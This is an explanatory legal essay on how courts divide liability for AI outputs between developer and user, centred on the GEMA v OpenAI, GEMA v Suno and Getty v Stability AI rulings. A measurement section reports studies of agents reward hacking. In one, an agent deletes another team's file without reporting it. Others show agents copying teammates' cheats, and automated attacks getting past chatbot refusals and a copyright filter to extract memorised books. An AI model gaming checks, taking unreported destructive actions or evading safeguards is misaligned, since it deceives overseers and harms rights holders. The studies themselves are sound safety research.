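# Who answers for an AI system's output: dividing responsibility between the developer who designed it and the user who prompted it

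## What the developer decides, what the user decides, and how law assigns a loss

At least two parties contribute to an AI system's output. The developer chooses the data, trains the model and builds a product around it, and the user writes the prompt. When the output infringes a right, defames someone or leads to an injury, liability law determines which of them must stop the conduct, pay for the loss or share the payment. Courts have few rules made for AI, so they mostly apply doctrines developed for printers, employers, car makers and website hosts. The result often depends on how much of the output a judge attributes to the design and how much to the prompt.

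A German copyright case is a simple example of the problem. Lawyers for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Their prompts were short requests for the lyrics, the chorus or the first verse. ChatGPT returned the lyrics, with invented lines mixed in. GEMA argued that OpenAI had made these copies, since it had trained its models on the songs. According to Ulea in *OpenAI chatbots cannot use song lyrics without paying*, OpenAI argued that users were responsible because no lyrics would have appeared without their prompts. The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible, not the user, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), a judgment now under appeal.

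### From training data to finished output

The developer first decides which web pages to collect as training data, and OpenAI's collection included the nine lyrics. A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away, but a songwriter whose lyrics are on someone else's page has no control over their collection. The songwriter also can't see the risk because, according to GEMA's complaint, OpenAI treats the contents of its training data as a trade secret.

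Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute how likely each next word is. If a text recurs on many pages, the model can reproduce it almost word for word, an effect researchers call memorisation. Only the developer chooses the training method and can test for memorisation on a large scale. LG München I found that OpenAI had known of memorisation in its models since at least 2021. GEMA said that OpenAI could remove duplicates from the data and train again, or buy licences. OpenAI answered that current research offers no way to make a finished model unlearn one particular text.

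The developer also shapes the model's answers through later tuning, which users don't see. Its staff train the model on sample prompts with ideal answers, and human reviewers compare replies for clarity, relevance and politeness. OpenAI told the court that it keeps adjusting the parameters at this stage, partly to stop the model from repeating its training material.

Other choices shape the product without changing the model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The developer usually writes it, or else the deployer, the business or person that puts the model into service for others. Ordinary users rarely see it and cannot edit it. A paying ChatGPT user can, however, write something very similar by building a custom agent. GEMA's lawyers did so for some of their tests, telling the agent that it was an expert who could reproduce all song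 lyrics correctly and switching off its web search. Filters check the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Whoever runs the service decides whether to have filters and can tighten them without retraining the model. The operator can also see in its records what a great many people ask for, which no single user can.

The interface can increase the harm a model's output causes. ChatGPT stores conversations and offers public links to them that search engines can index, so a feature OpenAI built may expose an answer meant for one reader to strangers. Tool permissions determine whether the system can only write text or can also search, send messages and make payments. The developer decides which tools exist and when the system must stop for approval. The deployer or the user turns the tools on, and is usually the one who knows whether they give access to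 a test account or a company's only copy of its records.

The user alone chooses the prompt and knows its purpose, which the developer can at best infer. The user also decides what to do with the answer, and that step may be the one that causes the damage, since a false accusation harms nobody's reputation until a third person reads it. The main English reference here is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of existing law that a team of barristers drafted for this industry-led body and that was published in July 2026. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, the Taskforce's approach to defamation is a scale of how easily a party can be treated as a publisher. A business that fills its website with AI-written text is the easiest to treat as one, and a developer that only licensed its model is the hardest.

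The developer can see how often a system goes wrong across all its users but has little idea what any one of them is doing with it. Each user knows what they are using it for but can see little of how it performs for everyone else.

### How control moves when the model leaves the developer's servers

That chain describes a hosted chatbot, which the developer runs entirely. Many developers also offer a model through a programming interface (API) that lets another company's software send prompts and receive answers. Some publish the weights, the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it. The table shows who can change each step under the three arrangements.

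| Step | Hosted chatbot | Model behind an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and original training | Developer | Developer | Developer, but only for future versions |
| Later tuning | Developer | Developer, and the deployer where the developer sells tuning as a service | Anyone with a copy |
| System prompt | Developer; user in custom agents | Mostly the deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
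| Filters | Developer | Developer and deployer, each with their own | Whoever runs the copy |
| Interface and tools | Developer builds, user switches on | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Prompt and use of the result | User | User, within the deployer's product | User |
| Cutting off misuse | Developer closes the account | Developer cuts off the deployer, deployer cuts off the user | Nobody, once copies circulate |

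Whether the developer or the user controls a setting, large or small, can depend on how the user accesses the system. The Munich judgment describes a small one called temperature, which governs how often the system picks a less likely word and so how unpredictable its answers are. OpenAI sets it in the chatbot, but advanced users can set it themselves through the API.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry groups have differed over how much weight the first column deserves. In draft guidance on misuse, NIST concentrated on a model's initial developers, arguing that they contribute most to how people get access to the model, what it can do and what safeguards it has. The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers and users, objected that this neglects everyone further down the supply chain. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association,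 likewise wanted open and closed models treated separately. Both groups have members who would gain from a lighter duty on developers, but their point holds for the last column of the table, where a stranger can remove a developer's safeguard and the developer cannot restore it. It is much weaker for a hosted chatbot.

### Four parties, and two sorts of victim

Four parties recur in these disputes: the developer, the deployer, the user and the injured third party. One company may fill several roles. In the Munich case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, GEMA's lawyers were the users, and the songwriters whose rights GEMA enforces were the third parties. Longer chains are common in business. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives an example in which any of three parties might bear a single loss: the business that relied on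 the AI, the supplier of the application or the developer of the underlying model. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), accountability is difficult to allocate partly because models like GPT-4 serve as a base for many applications, so their developers know little about most of the uses.

The developer's defence depends partly on whether the victim is the user or somebody else. A user who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice has contributed to their own harm. They agreed to the terms of service and could perhaps have checked the advice, and the developer will raise both points to reduce or defeat the claim. A songwriter whose work was copied, or a stranger who was defamed, never agreed to the terms and had no chance to check the output. The user's carelessness is no defence to that victim's claim against the developer,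 though it may allow the victim to sue the user as well.

### The concepts that turn causes into liability

*Direct liability* is liability for committing the wrongful act oneself, as a newspaper does when it prints a libel. *Secondary liability* is liability for causing, encouraging or assisting someone else's wrong, as a man does when he lends his van for a burglary he knows about. Secondary liability requires another wrongdoer, and an AI system cannot be one because it has no legal personality. For the same reason, nobody is liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee, a point that Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) draws from the English statement. So if the user did nothing unlawful, the developer is generally liable directly or not at all. This could have mattered in the Munich case, because German copyright law lets private individuals, but not companies,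 make some copies for their own use. If the judges had named the user as the maker of the copies, the user might have had a defence, and GEMA might have had nobody to hold liable for that copying.

*Negligence* is liability for carelessness. A firm that sells a medical triage tool without testing it on children's symptoms is a plausible defendant when a child comes to harm. Ashurst, a law firm, sets out the steps: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty required, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. A bad output does not prove that the defendant fell below the standard. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) emphasises what people did when they designed, tested and deployed the system. Being able to change a system can also help to create the duty. In the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an application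 developer may take on a duty of care by continuing to send out software updates. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists this among the findings that some may find surprising.

*Strict liability* applies regardless of how much care was taken. If a kettle with faulty wiring burns its buyer, the manufacturer pays however well it ran the factory. The Law Gazette reported that England's strict liability regime for products does not cover pure software, which may leave a gap when an AI system causes harm even though everyone deployed it reasonably.

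Causation has two parts. The test for *factual causation* is usually what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the cars would still have collided if the driver had braked. For AI outputs this test rarely separates the parties, since the lyrics would not have appeared without both the training and the prompt. Sometimes nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, because several companies contributed to an opaque system. English courts can then, in some cases, accept proof that a breach contributed more than trivially to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Taskforce added a discussion of this to its final text.

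*Legal causation* does more to determine who is liable. It concerns whether a factual cause is close enough to the harm to justify liability. If a mechanic leaves a garage unlocked and a thief takes a car and runs someone over, many courts would hold only the thief liable. The Taskforce reasons similarly about independent wrongdoers who misuse a model, and it expects that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility that some defendants will go further and argue that an unpredicted output itself breaks the chain of causation, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. That argument looks weak where the developer knew about the type of error.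 A company may know that chatbots invent statements about named people even if it can't predict a particular statement.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that the law can keep dividing responsibility by cause. They argue that when a person sets the goal and a newer system chooses its own sources and steps, human and machine contributions mix so thoroughly that nobody can reliably separate them. They would replace causal tests with strict liability or no-fault schemes for particular sectors. Their case is strongest for research agents and similar tools. They accept that the roles remain clear for an image generator, where a person prompts and selects and the system draws. A short question that makes a system reproduce a famous lyric seems closer to the image generator than to the research agent.

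When a court finds more than one party at fault, it must divide the loss. *Comparative fault* reduces or divides damages by share of blame. A cyclist who rode without lights and bears 20 per cent of the blame for a €100,000 injury recovers €80,000. *Joint and several liability* determines who bears the loss when one of the wrongdoers cannot pay. Suppose a developer is 70 per cent to blame for a stranger's €100,000 loss and a user with no money is 30 per cent to blame. If each answers only for their own share, the stranger collects €70,000. Under joint and several liability, the stranger collects all €100,000 from the developer, who may then claim €30,000 from the user but will probably never recover it. The Munich court applied this rule to two OpenAI companies when it ordered them to bear 80 per cent of the costs of the case, so GEMA can demand that whole sum from either. The right to claim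 back matters a lot when the party that paid was not really the one at fault. Mills & Reeve report the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that remains liable to a patient for a defect in a diagnostic tool it bought, and may seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

### What an early ruling decides

Few AI liability cases have reached a final judgment, and many of the American decisions that lawyers cite are rulings on a *motion to dismiss*, in which the defendant asks the judge to end the case before the parties have exchanged evidence. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a plausible legal claim. Suppose a shopkeeper alleges that a chatbot invented a fraud conviction for him and that the developer ignored his complaints. If the judge denies the motion, the shopkeeper can try to prove this, but nobody has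 yet found that the chatbot produced the statement or that the developer did anything wrong. Lawyers can learn more from a ruling that grants the motion, because it may mean that the claim fails even if the alleged facts are true, though judges often let the claimant try again with a better complaint.

A *preliminary injunction* is a temporary order to do or stop doing something until the court decides the case. An American federal judge weighs whether the claimant is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, how the order would burden each side, and the public interest. The judge may therefore refuse an injunction because the matter is not urgent, without deciding who is liable. German courts also issue interim injunctions, and they accept sworn statements and other readily available evidence in place of full proof.

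GEMA's victory came after a hearing on the merits, so it carries more weight than either. However, the judges held OpenAI liable for damages only in principle and set no amount, because the company must first disclose how far it used the lyrics and what it earned. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could still reverse the result. The scholarly and professional statements, including the Taskforce's text, do not bind courts. Neither will the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, whose advisers met to discuss a draft in June 2026.

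## Measuring how much of an output comes from the design and how much from the prompt

The Munich lyrics needed both the training and the prompt. To show a judge which mattered more, a tester can change one and keep the other the same. The tester can measure the effect of the design by giving several models identical prompts and comparing how often each produces the harmful result. Measuring the effect of the prompt means using one model and changing only the wording or the material that comes with it. Either comparison takes many runs, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

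### Identical tasks, different models

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a comparison of models on fixed tasks to measure reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut past the check on its work instead of doing the job. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

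Differences in what users typed cannot explain a gap of 62 points, because the tasks were the same. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the gap doesn't simply separate careful companies from careless ones. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that a rate like 62.8% is inherent in the technology, though it could fairly say that nobody has reached zero. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating.

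The figures are less precise than they look. Faisal reports that the tests used 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a margin of error running from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for such a margin to explain. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical the tasks are. The firm pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

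Gray Swan's comparison shows that a developer's choices about data, training and tuning mattered together, but not which choice was at fault. For a court, this is the bigger limitation when a claimant must identify a particular failing. A good score on one hazard also doesn't guarantee a good score on another, so the useful score in a lawsuit is the one for the type of harm in dispute. Google's newest models, for example, cheated more than the leaders but were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

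Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, which included 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Because contestants can adapt their prompts to the model they face, these rates separate the effect of the design from that of the prompt less cleanly than the fixed scenarios do.

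### One model, different prompts

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, tested two models with and without a prompt telling them to look for exploits, meaning ways to pass a check without solving the task. EleutherAI had trained both models further on examples of exploits, and tested them on 13 new types. With the instruction, both models used exploits in about 35% of cases. Without it, GPT-OSS 20B still did so in about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B fell below 5%. The instruction therefore added about 10 percentage points for GPT-OSS and more than 30 for Qwen. A user who told Qwen to cheat contributed most of the result, whereas a user of GPT-OSS would often have got the cheating without asking. Because of the extra training, these aren't rates for products on sale, but they show that a prompt's contribution can depend heavily on the model.

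Tests like these need a reliable count of the cheating, but human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model takes one. It compares models and varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, to test whether a warning prevents its use. If a warning does prevent it, that would be relevant evidence for a developer who accuses a user of giving careless instructions.

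What a user types is often only a small part of what an agent reads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, varying what the agents could see of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. These groups had the same user instruction and model training, so the difference came from the shared record. The deployer will often be the one who decides what agents can read of each other's work.

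### Memorised text

Copyright disputes have produced some of the most detailed measurements. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, a property of the model, from extraction, when the model reproduces the text. A short match proves neither, since it may be a common phrase or repeat words from the prompt. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or about 37 words. They can also run the same test on a book published after the model's training. The model cannot have memorised that book, so any match is a false alarm.

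*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure to test 14 downloadable models for memorised text from 200 books. Memorisation varied by model and by book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Because the procedure was the same for every model, the differences between models on the same book must come from their developers' choices.

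Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters on top of the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each one the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used an automated attack that submits altered versions of the request until one succeeds. Once a system complied, they mostly asked it to keep going. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

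| System | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by the share recovered, because they tuned the settings separately for each one. The responses to the opening request are easier to compare, since all four systems received the same instruction. Claude refused that request, then produced nearly the whole book under attack. The refusal kept the text from ordinary users but did not remove it from the model. If a court asks who caused a copy, a user who needed 258 attempts looks much more responsible than one who needed a single instruction. However, the attempts could recover the book only because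 the model had memorised it.

Even the Gemini result came from researchers who deliberately asked for an exact copy and then asked 171 times for more. GEMA's lawyers only asked for the words of a song, as an ordinary fan might. A laboratory test measures how often a prompt succeeds, but not how often real users type anything like it. The same difficulty affected the expert evidence in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English case about an image generator.

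The evidence on filters is weaker, because Ahmed and colleagues did not run the same requests with a filter on and then off. In early trials, Google's system stopped returning text and indicated that a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material was the reason. The researchers got past it by adjusting their settings and requests. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a more persistent procedure recovered further text, so the 4.0% reflects the strength of its refusals more than how much it had memorized. These safeguards evidently increased the effort a user needed, but the results don't show by how much.

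The effect of duplicates in the training data is even harder to assess, because outsiders cannot count the copies of a song or novel in a commercial training set. Ahmed and colleagues chose books they knew were in several widely used collections, mostly ones that Llama had memorised heavily. Even so, most of their runs recovered 10% of a book or less. That pattern would be consistent with an effect of repetition, but it doesn't measure the effect. To measure it cleanly in a commercial model, someone would have to train two versions that differ only in their duplicates, which only the developer can do.

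A poor test can credit the model with the prompt's contribution, as one disputed experiment shows. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models fine-tuned on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. The prompts contained detailed plot summaries of each passage, and the headline measure counted matches of only five words, pooled over 100 answers per passage. Cooper objects that a capable model could rebuild many such phrases from the names and events in the summary. In 24 of the 243 results, the paper reported that the model had reproduced between 20% and 51% of a book, although no single answer matched its passage for more than 20 words. The paper also didn't test books published after training. Cooper co-wrote the two extraction studies above and so has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, but the objection is sound. It doesn't undermine the paper's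 longest matches, one of them about 460 words, because a model could hardly assemble those by chance. Prospective plaintiffs have asked Cooper about citing the paper, and the long passages would be stronger evidence for them than the percentages.

### Dividing a harm between two causes

Suppose a tester has made both comparisons and knows the harm rate for every combination. The numbers in this example are invented.

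| | Plain prompt | Provoking prompt | Added by the provoking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 points |
| Weak design | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Added by the weak design | 4.9 points | 38 points | |

When a user provokes the weak system and harm follows, the risk of harm was 40%, which is 39.9 points higher than the 0.1% risk from a plain prompt to a safe system. There are two correct ways to divide this increase, depending on which change is counted first. If the weak design is counted first, it adds 4.9 points and the provoking prompt adds 35, so the developer's share of the increase is 12%. If the prompt is counted first, it adds 1.9 points and the design adds 38, so the developer's share is 95%.

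The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation, is the average over all possible orders. With two causes there are only two:

- Design: (4.9 + 38) ÷ 2 = 21.45 points
- Prompt: (1.9 + 35) ÷ 2 = 18.45 points

The shares add up to 39.9. On a €100,000 loss, the developer would pay about €53,800 and the user about €46,200.

The weak design alone adds 4.9 points and the provoking prompt alone adds 1.9, for a total of 6.8. The remaining 33.1 points appear only when the two are combined. The Shapley value's averaging splits them equally, which is a choice that the data doesn't require. Similarly, if someone doubles both the length and the width of a rectangle, the area quadruples, and no measurement can determine how much of the increase is due to the length. When causes multiply each other's effects, or come close to it as they do here, most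 of the harm is joint, and dividing it requires a rule from outside the data.

The usual test of factual causation doesn't show how much of the harm to attribute to the design and how much to the prompt. The provoking prompt to the weak system carried a 40% risk of harm. With a safe design, the same prompt would have carried a 2% risk, so about 95% of these harms would not have happened. With a plain prompt to the weak system, the risk would have been 5%, so about 87.5% would not have happened. On the balance of probabilities, the developer and the user each caused the harm, and the two percentages can't be shares of it because they add up to far more than 100.

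Economists have worked on rules for dividing the joint part. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) studies wrongs that follow one another, as a user's prompt follows a developer's design. It shows that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to the two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US law on civil wrongs, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the example, each party would first bear what it added alone. A judge who thought the developer 80% to blame would then assign it 80% of the joint 33.1 points, for a total of 31.38, and leave the user with 8.52.

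Dehez and Ferey (2024), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, define an acceptable judgment as one to which no group of wrongdoers can object. By that standard, the developer's share in the example could be anywhere from 4.9 to 38 points. They also show that every acceptable division corresponds to some set of weights. So a judge who announces a percentage without explaining it has still implicitly taken a view on blame, and the parties can work out what that view was.

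The Shapley value has an advantage where either cause alone would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that each would have destroyed. Under the usual test, neither fire counts as a cause, because removing either one would not have saved the house. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to such cases, and with two equal fires it assigns half the loss to each. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* favours the Shapley value over the NESS test, partly for its mathematical properties. Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

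### What a causal share leaves out

The calculation depends on which safe design the tester picks for comparison. Suppose the best design the developer could realistically have offered had harm rates of 1% and 20% instead of 0.1% and 2%. The design's share then falls to 12 points and the prompt's rises to 27, so the developer bears 31% of the loss instead of 54%, even though the product and the prompt are the same. Deciding what the developer should have built is a legal judgment. American product law makes it by asking whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that was feasible at acceptable cost.

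Causal shares also don't reflect what the parties knew or wanted. A novelist researching a plot and a fraudster planning a crime could type the same words and get the same answer, and the table would show the same shares for both. The shares would also be the same whether the developer had known about the weakness for years or had no means of discovering it. A court that divides damages by blame needs evidence of knowledge and intent, which more test runs can't provide.

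Often these measurements will be unavailable because commercial systems change. By the end of November 2025, about two months after their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own chat interface. A claimant who sues a year after the harm may be unable to test the system that caused it unless the developer has kept a copy.

A judge can order a developer to pay 54% of a loss, but some remedies, such as an injunction against infringement, can't be divided. To grant an injunction, the judge must decide whose act the infringement was, and courts applying German copyright law approach that question by looking at who controlled the copying.

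## Who performed the act: rulings on outputs that simple prompts produced

When an AI output infringes a right, the test for who performed the act depends partly on which right the claimant relies on. A copyright owner can object to copying and, separately, to communicating the work to the public. A trade mark owner can object when a business uses the mark without permission. The developer can respond to any of these claims by arguing that the user performed the act. Courts in Munich and London have rejected that argument where ordinary prompts produced the output. American copyright law has a rule that gives the developer a better chance of succeeding with it.

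### Nine songs and a few short questions

The nine songs in *GEMA v OpenAI* are Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", 2raumwohnung's "36 Grad", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Die Ärzte's "Junge", and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski: "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". GEMA's lawyers asked for the lyrics in short prompts, and in some tests they first asked for the guitar chords.

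OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy because the prompt largely determines the content and the operator cannot know in advance what the model will write. OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by trying its prompts several times and by setting up some custom agents as experts on song lyrics.

For the copying claim, LG München I followed the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which applies the criminal law's rules on who commits an offence and who only takes part in it. The person who commits the act is the one with *control over the act* (Tatherrschaft), who governs whether and how it happens. Someone else may carry out the final step. For example, a poisoner who gives an unsuspecting nurse a doctored syringe controls the killing, although the nurse gives the injection.

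The judges found that OpenAI had this control. It ran the models, for which lyrics had been selected as training data, and was responsible for their architecture and the resulting memorisation. The judges accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output, but simple prompts had produced these outputs, so the models had largely determined their content. In the court's view, a user who merely triggers the copying with a prompt is not the one who performs it.

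When an online service records songs from internet radio for a customer, German law treats the customer as the copier because the service only supplies the equipment. The judges refused to treat ChatGPT as such a recording device. They also distinguished it from a sales platform, whose operator isn't responsible for what sellers put in their offers. With both the recording service and the platform, someone else supplies the content, whereas the lyrics came from OpenAI's own model.

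The claim about communicating the lyrics to the public falls under EU law, which has a different test. A company that only provides infrastructure for other people's communications is liable only if it meets additional conditions, such as playing a central role and acting deliberately. OpenAI wanted the court to apply these conditions to it too. The judges answered that the conditions exist to extend liability to intermediaries and can't be used to protect a company that itself opens access to the works. They added that OpenAI would have met the conditions anyway, since it knew about memorisation and ran the service for profit.

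The reasoning is weakest in its reliance on the word "simple". The judges did not define a provoked output, and their passage on control doesn't discuss GEMA's custom agents. A short prompt can still dictate the result, as when a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back. The judges came closer to a usable test in their passage on communication to the public, where they noted that the prompts, which named the song but did not supply its words, had not specified any content.

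GEMA also won a claim that did not involve a user's actions. The court held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was itself a copy. OpenAI would therefore remain liable for that copy even if a user had provoked a particular output. The judges inferred from the model's answers to simple prompts that it contained the lyrics. An answer that a user had largely dictated would be much weaker evidence of this.

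The order forbids OpenAI to copy the lyrics in its models, or to copy them or make them available in chatbot outputs, whether in whole, in part or in altered form. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for up to six months. OpenAI's American company must disclose its use of the lyrics and its revenue from them since 30 November 2022, and its Irish company must do so from 14 December 2023. Besides damages, whose amount has not been set, both companies must pay €4,620.70 of GEMA's pre-trial legal fees, with interest. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the order in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at the companies' expense. OpenAI asked for at least six months to adapt, but the court gave it no extra time.

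The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by crediting them with lines they had not written. That protection applies when someone attributes another person's work to an author, and the court regarded these outputs as altered versions of the songwriters' own lyrics. OpenAI's appeal is pending under file number 6 U 3662/25 e, and the published judgment lists no date for a decision.

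### The same prompt 176 times

In *GEMA v Suno*, the user contributed far more. Suno turns text into recorded music. GEMA's staff and lawyers pasted in the full original lyrics of well-known songs, along with the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s". GEMA claimed that Suno's output copied the original compositions. To get the recordings it put before the court, GEMA entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, for a total of 338 prompts. It then selected the recording of each song that showed the copying most plainly.

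Suno therefore had a better argument than OpenAI. It said that lyrics determine the number of syllables and the stresses, and therefore the rhythm and the outline of the melody. Suno argued that GEMA had breached the terms of use by deliberately giving the system as much information about the originals as it could, and that the result therefore could not be attributed to Suno.

LG München I (2026) rejected the argument on 31 July 2026. The prompts contained words and a general style, but no melody, harmony or arrangement. Repeating them did not shift control to the user either. If neither the prompt nor the model's parameters change, the system draws each answer from the same probabilities, so no attempt steers the next one. In the clearest description of provocation in the two judgments, the judges contrasted this with a user who keeps changing the input and directs the output with evaluative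 or suggestive instructions.

The court also had evidence that GEMA had used Suno much as ordinary people do. YouTube tutorials explained how to make cover versions by entering famous lyrics, and in February 2025 a Reddit user was surprised that Suno had begun to reject such lyrics. Suno pointed to a filter that blocks protected lyrics, but GEMA replied that Suno had no such filter when the lawsuit began. Regardless of when the filter was introduced, a company that can block such prompts has some control over the resulting outputs.

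Suno's point about rhythm has some merit. The judges cited research by Roh and colleagues in which nonsense words that imitated the sound of a song's lyrics led Suno to produce music very close to the original. So the sound of the prompt does guide the system. But words rarely determine a tune. "Amazing Grace" can be sung to the melody of "The House of the Rising Sun", and nothing in the words would lead a system that had never been trained on either tune to produce one of them.

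The reasoning about repetition is correct for each attempt, but a user who keeps trying makes a copy much more likely to exist, even without steering the model. If a prompt produces a recognisable copy 1% of the time, a person who enters it 176 times has an 83% chance of getting at least one. One user's persistence matters little if many people each try once. The judges noted that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. If one visitor in a hundred had entered such a prompt once, a success rate of 1 in 176 would have produced about 125 copies, and a rate of 1 in 4 about 5,500. The true rates may be higher, since GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing music.

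The court did dismiss one claim because of the repetition. German copyright law has a specific right to make a work available, which requires that people can access it at a time of their choosing. A user who may need 176 attempts doesn't have that choice, and GEMA had not submitted the other infringing recordings that might have shown the music to be easier to obtain. The court still found for GEMA under the broader right of communication to the public, and Suno had to bear all the costs. The court also rejected Suno's defence based on the EU's immunity for hosts of other people's content. That issue arises again with Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results.

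### A watermark nobody asked for

In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the disputed part of the output was a watermark, which users had no reason to want. Getty's websites display the photographs it licenses with a watermark, which customers can remove only by paying for a licence. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced pictures with a version of the Getty Images or iStock watermark.

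Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped its claim that the image generator's outputs copied its photographs. Stability had blocked the prompts behind the examples in evidence, so Getty already had most of what an order would have given it. The case therefore did not settle who copies a photograph when a user prompts an image generator. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, had to decide the narrower question of who used the trade marks.

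Under European case law that still shapes English trade mark law, using a mark requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the use. Stability could point to three decisions in which a company escaped liability on this basis. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers chose other companies' trade marks as search keywords, and Google only provided the technical means. In *Coty* (2020), Amazon stored perfume for an outside seller without knowing the sale would infringe a mark. In *Daimler* (2016), a Hungarian garage had lost the right to call itself an authorised Mercedes dealer but could not get other websites to remove its old advertisements.

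The judge distinguished these cases because in each of them someone other than the defendant had decided to display the mark or sell the goods. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a picture of a garden has not decided to display a watermark, and the judge found that only Stability had control over the unwanted watermarks. The model's behaviour depends largely on its training images, which users did not choose.

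An expert at the trial had compared the model with Photoshop. The two differ because a Getty watermark appears in a Photoshop user's picture only if the user puts it there, while the model can produce one that the user doesn't want. The judge drew a similar distinction between an output that a user seeks and one that no user wants. If someone deliberately prompts for the watermark, Stability has a much better argument that the user is responsible.

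She also recognised that Stability had less control over models that people had downloaded. It could block prompts on its own service, as it did during this lawsuit, but not on other people's computers.

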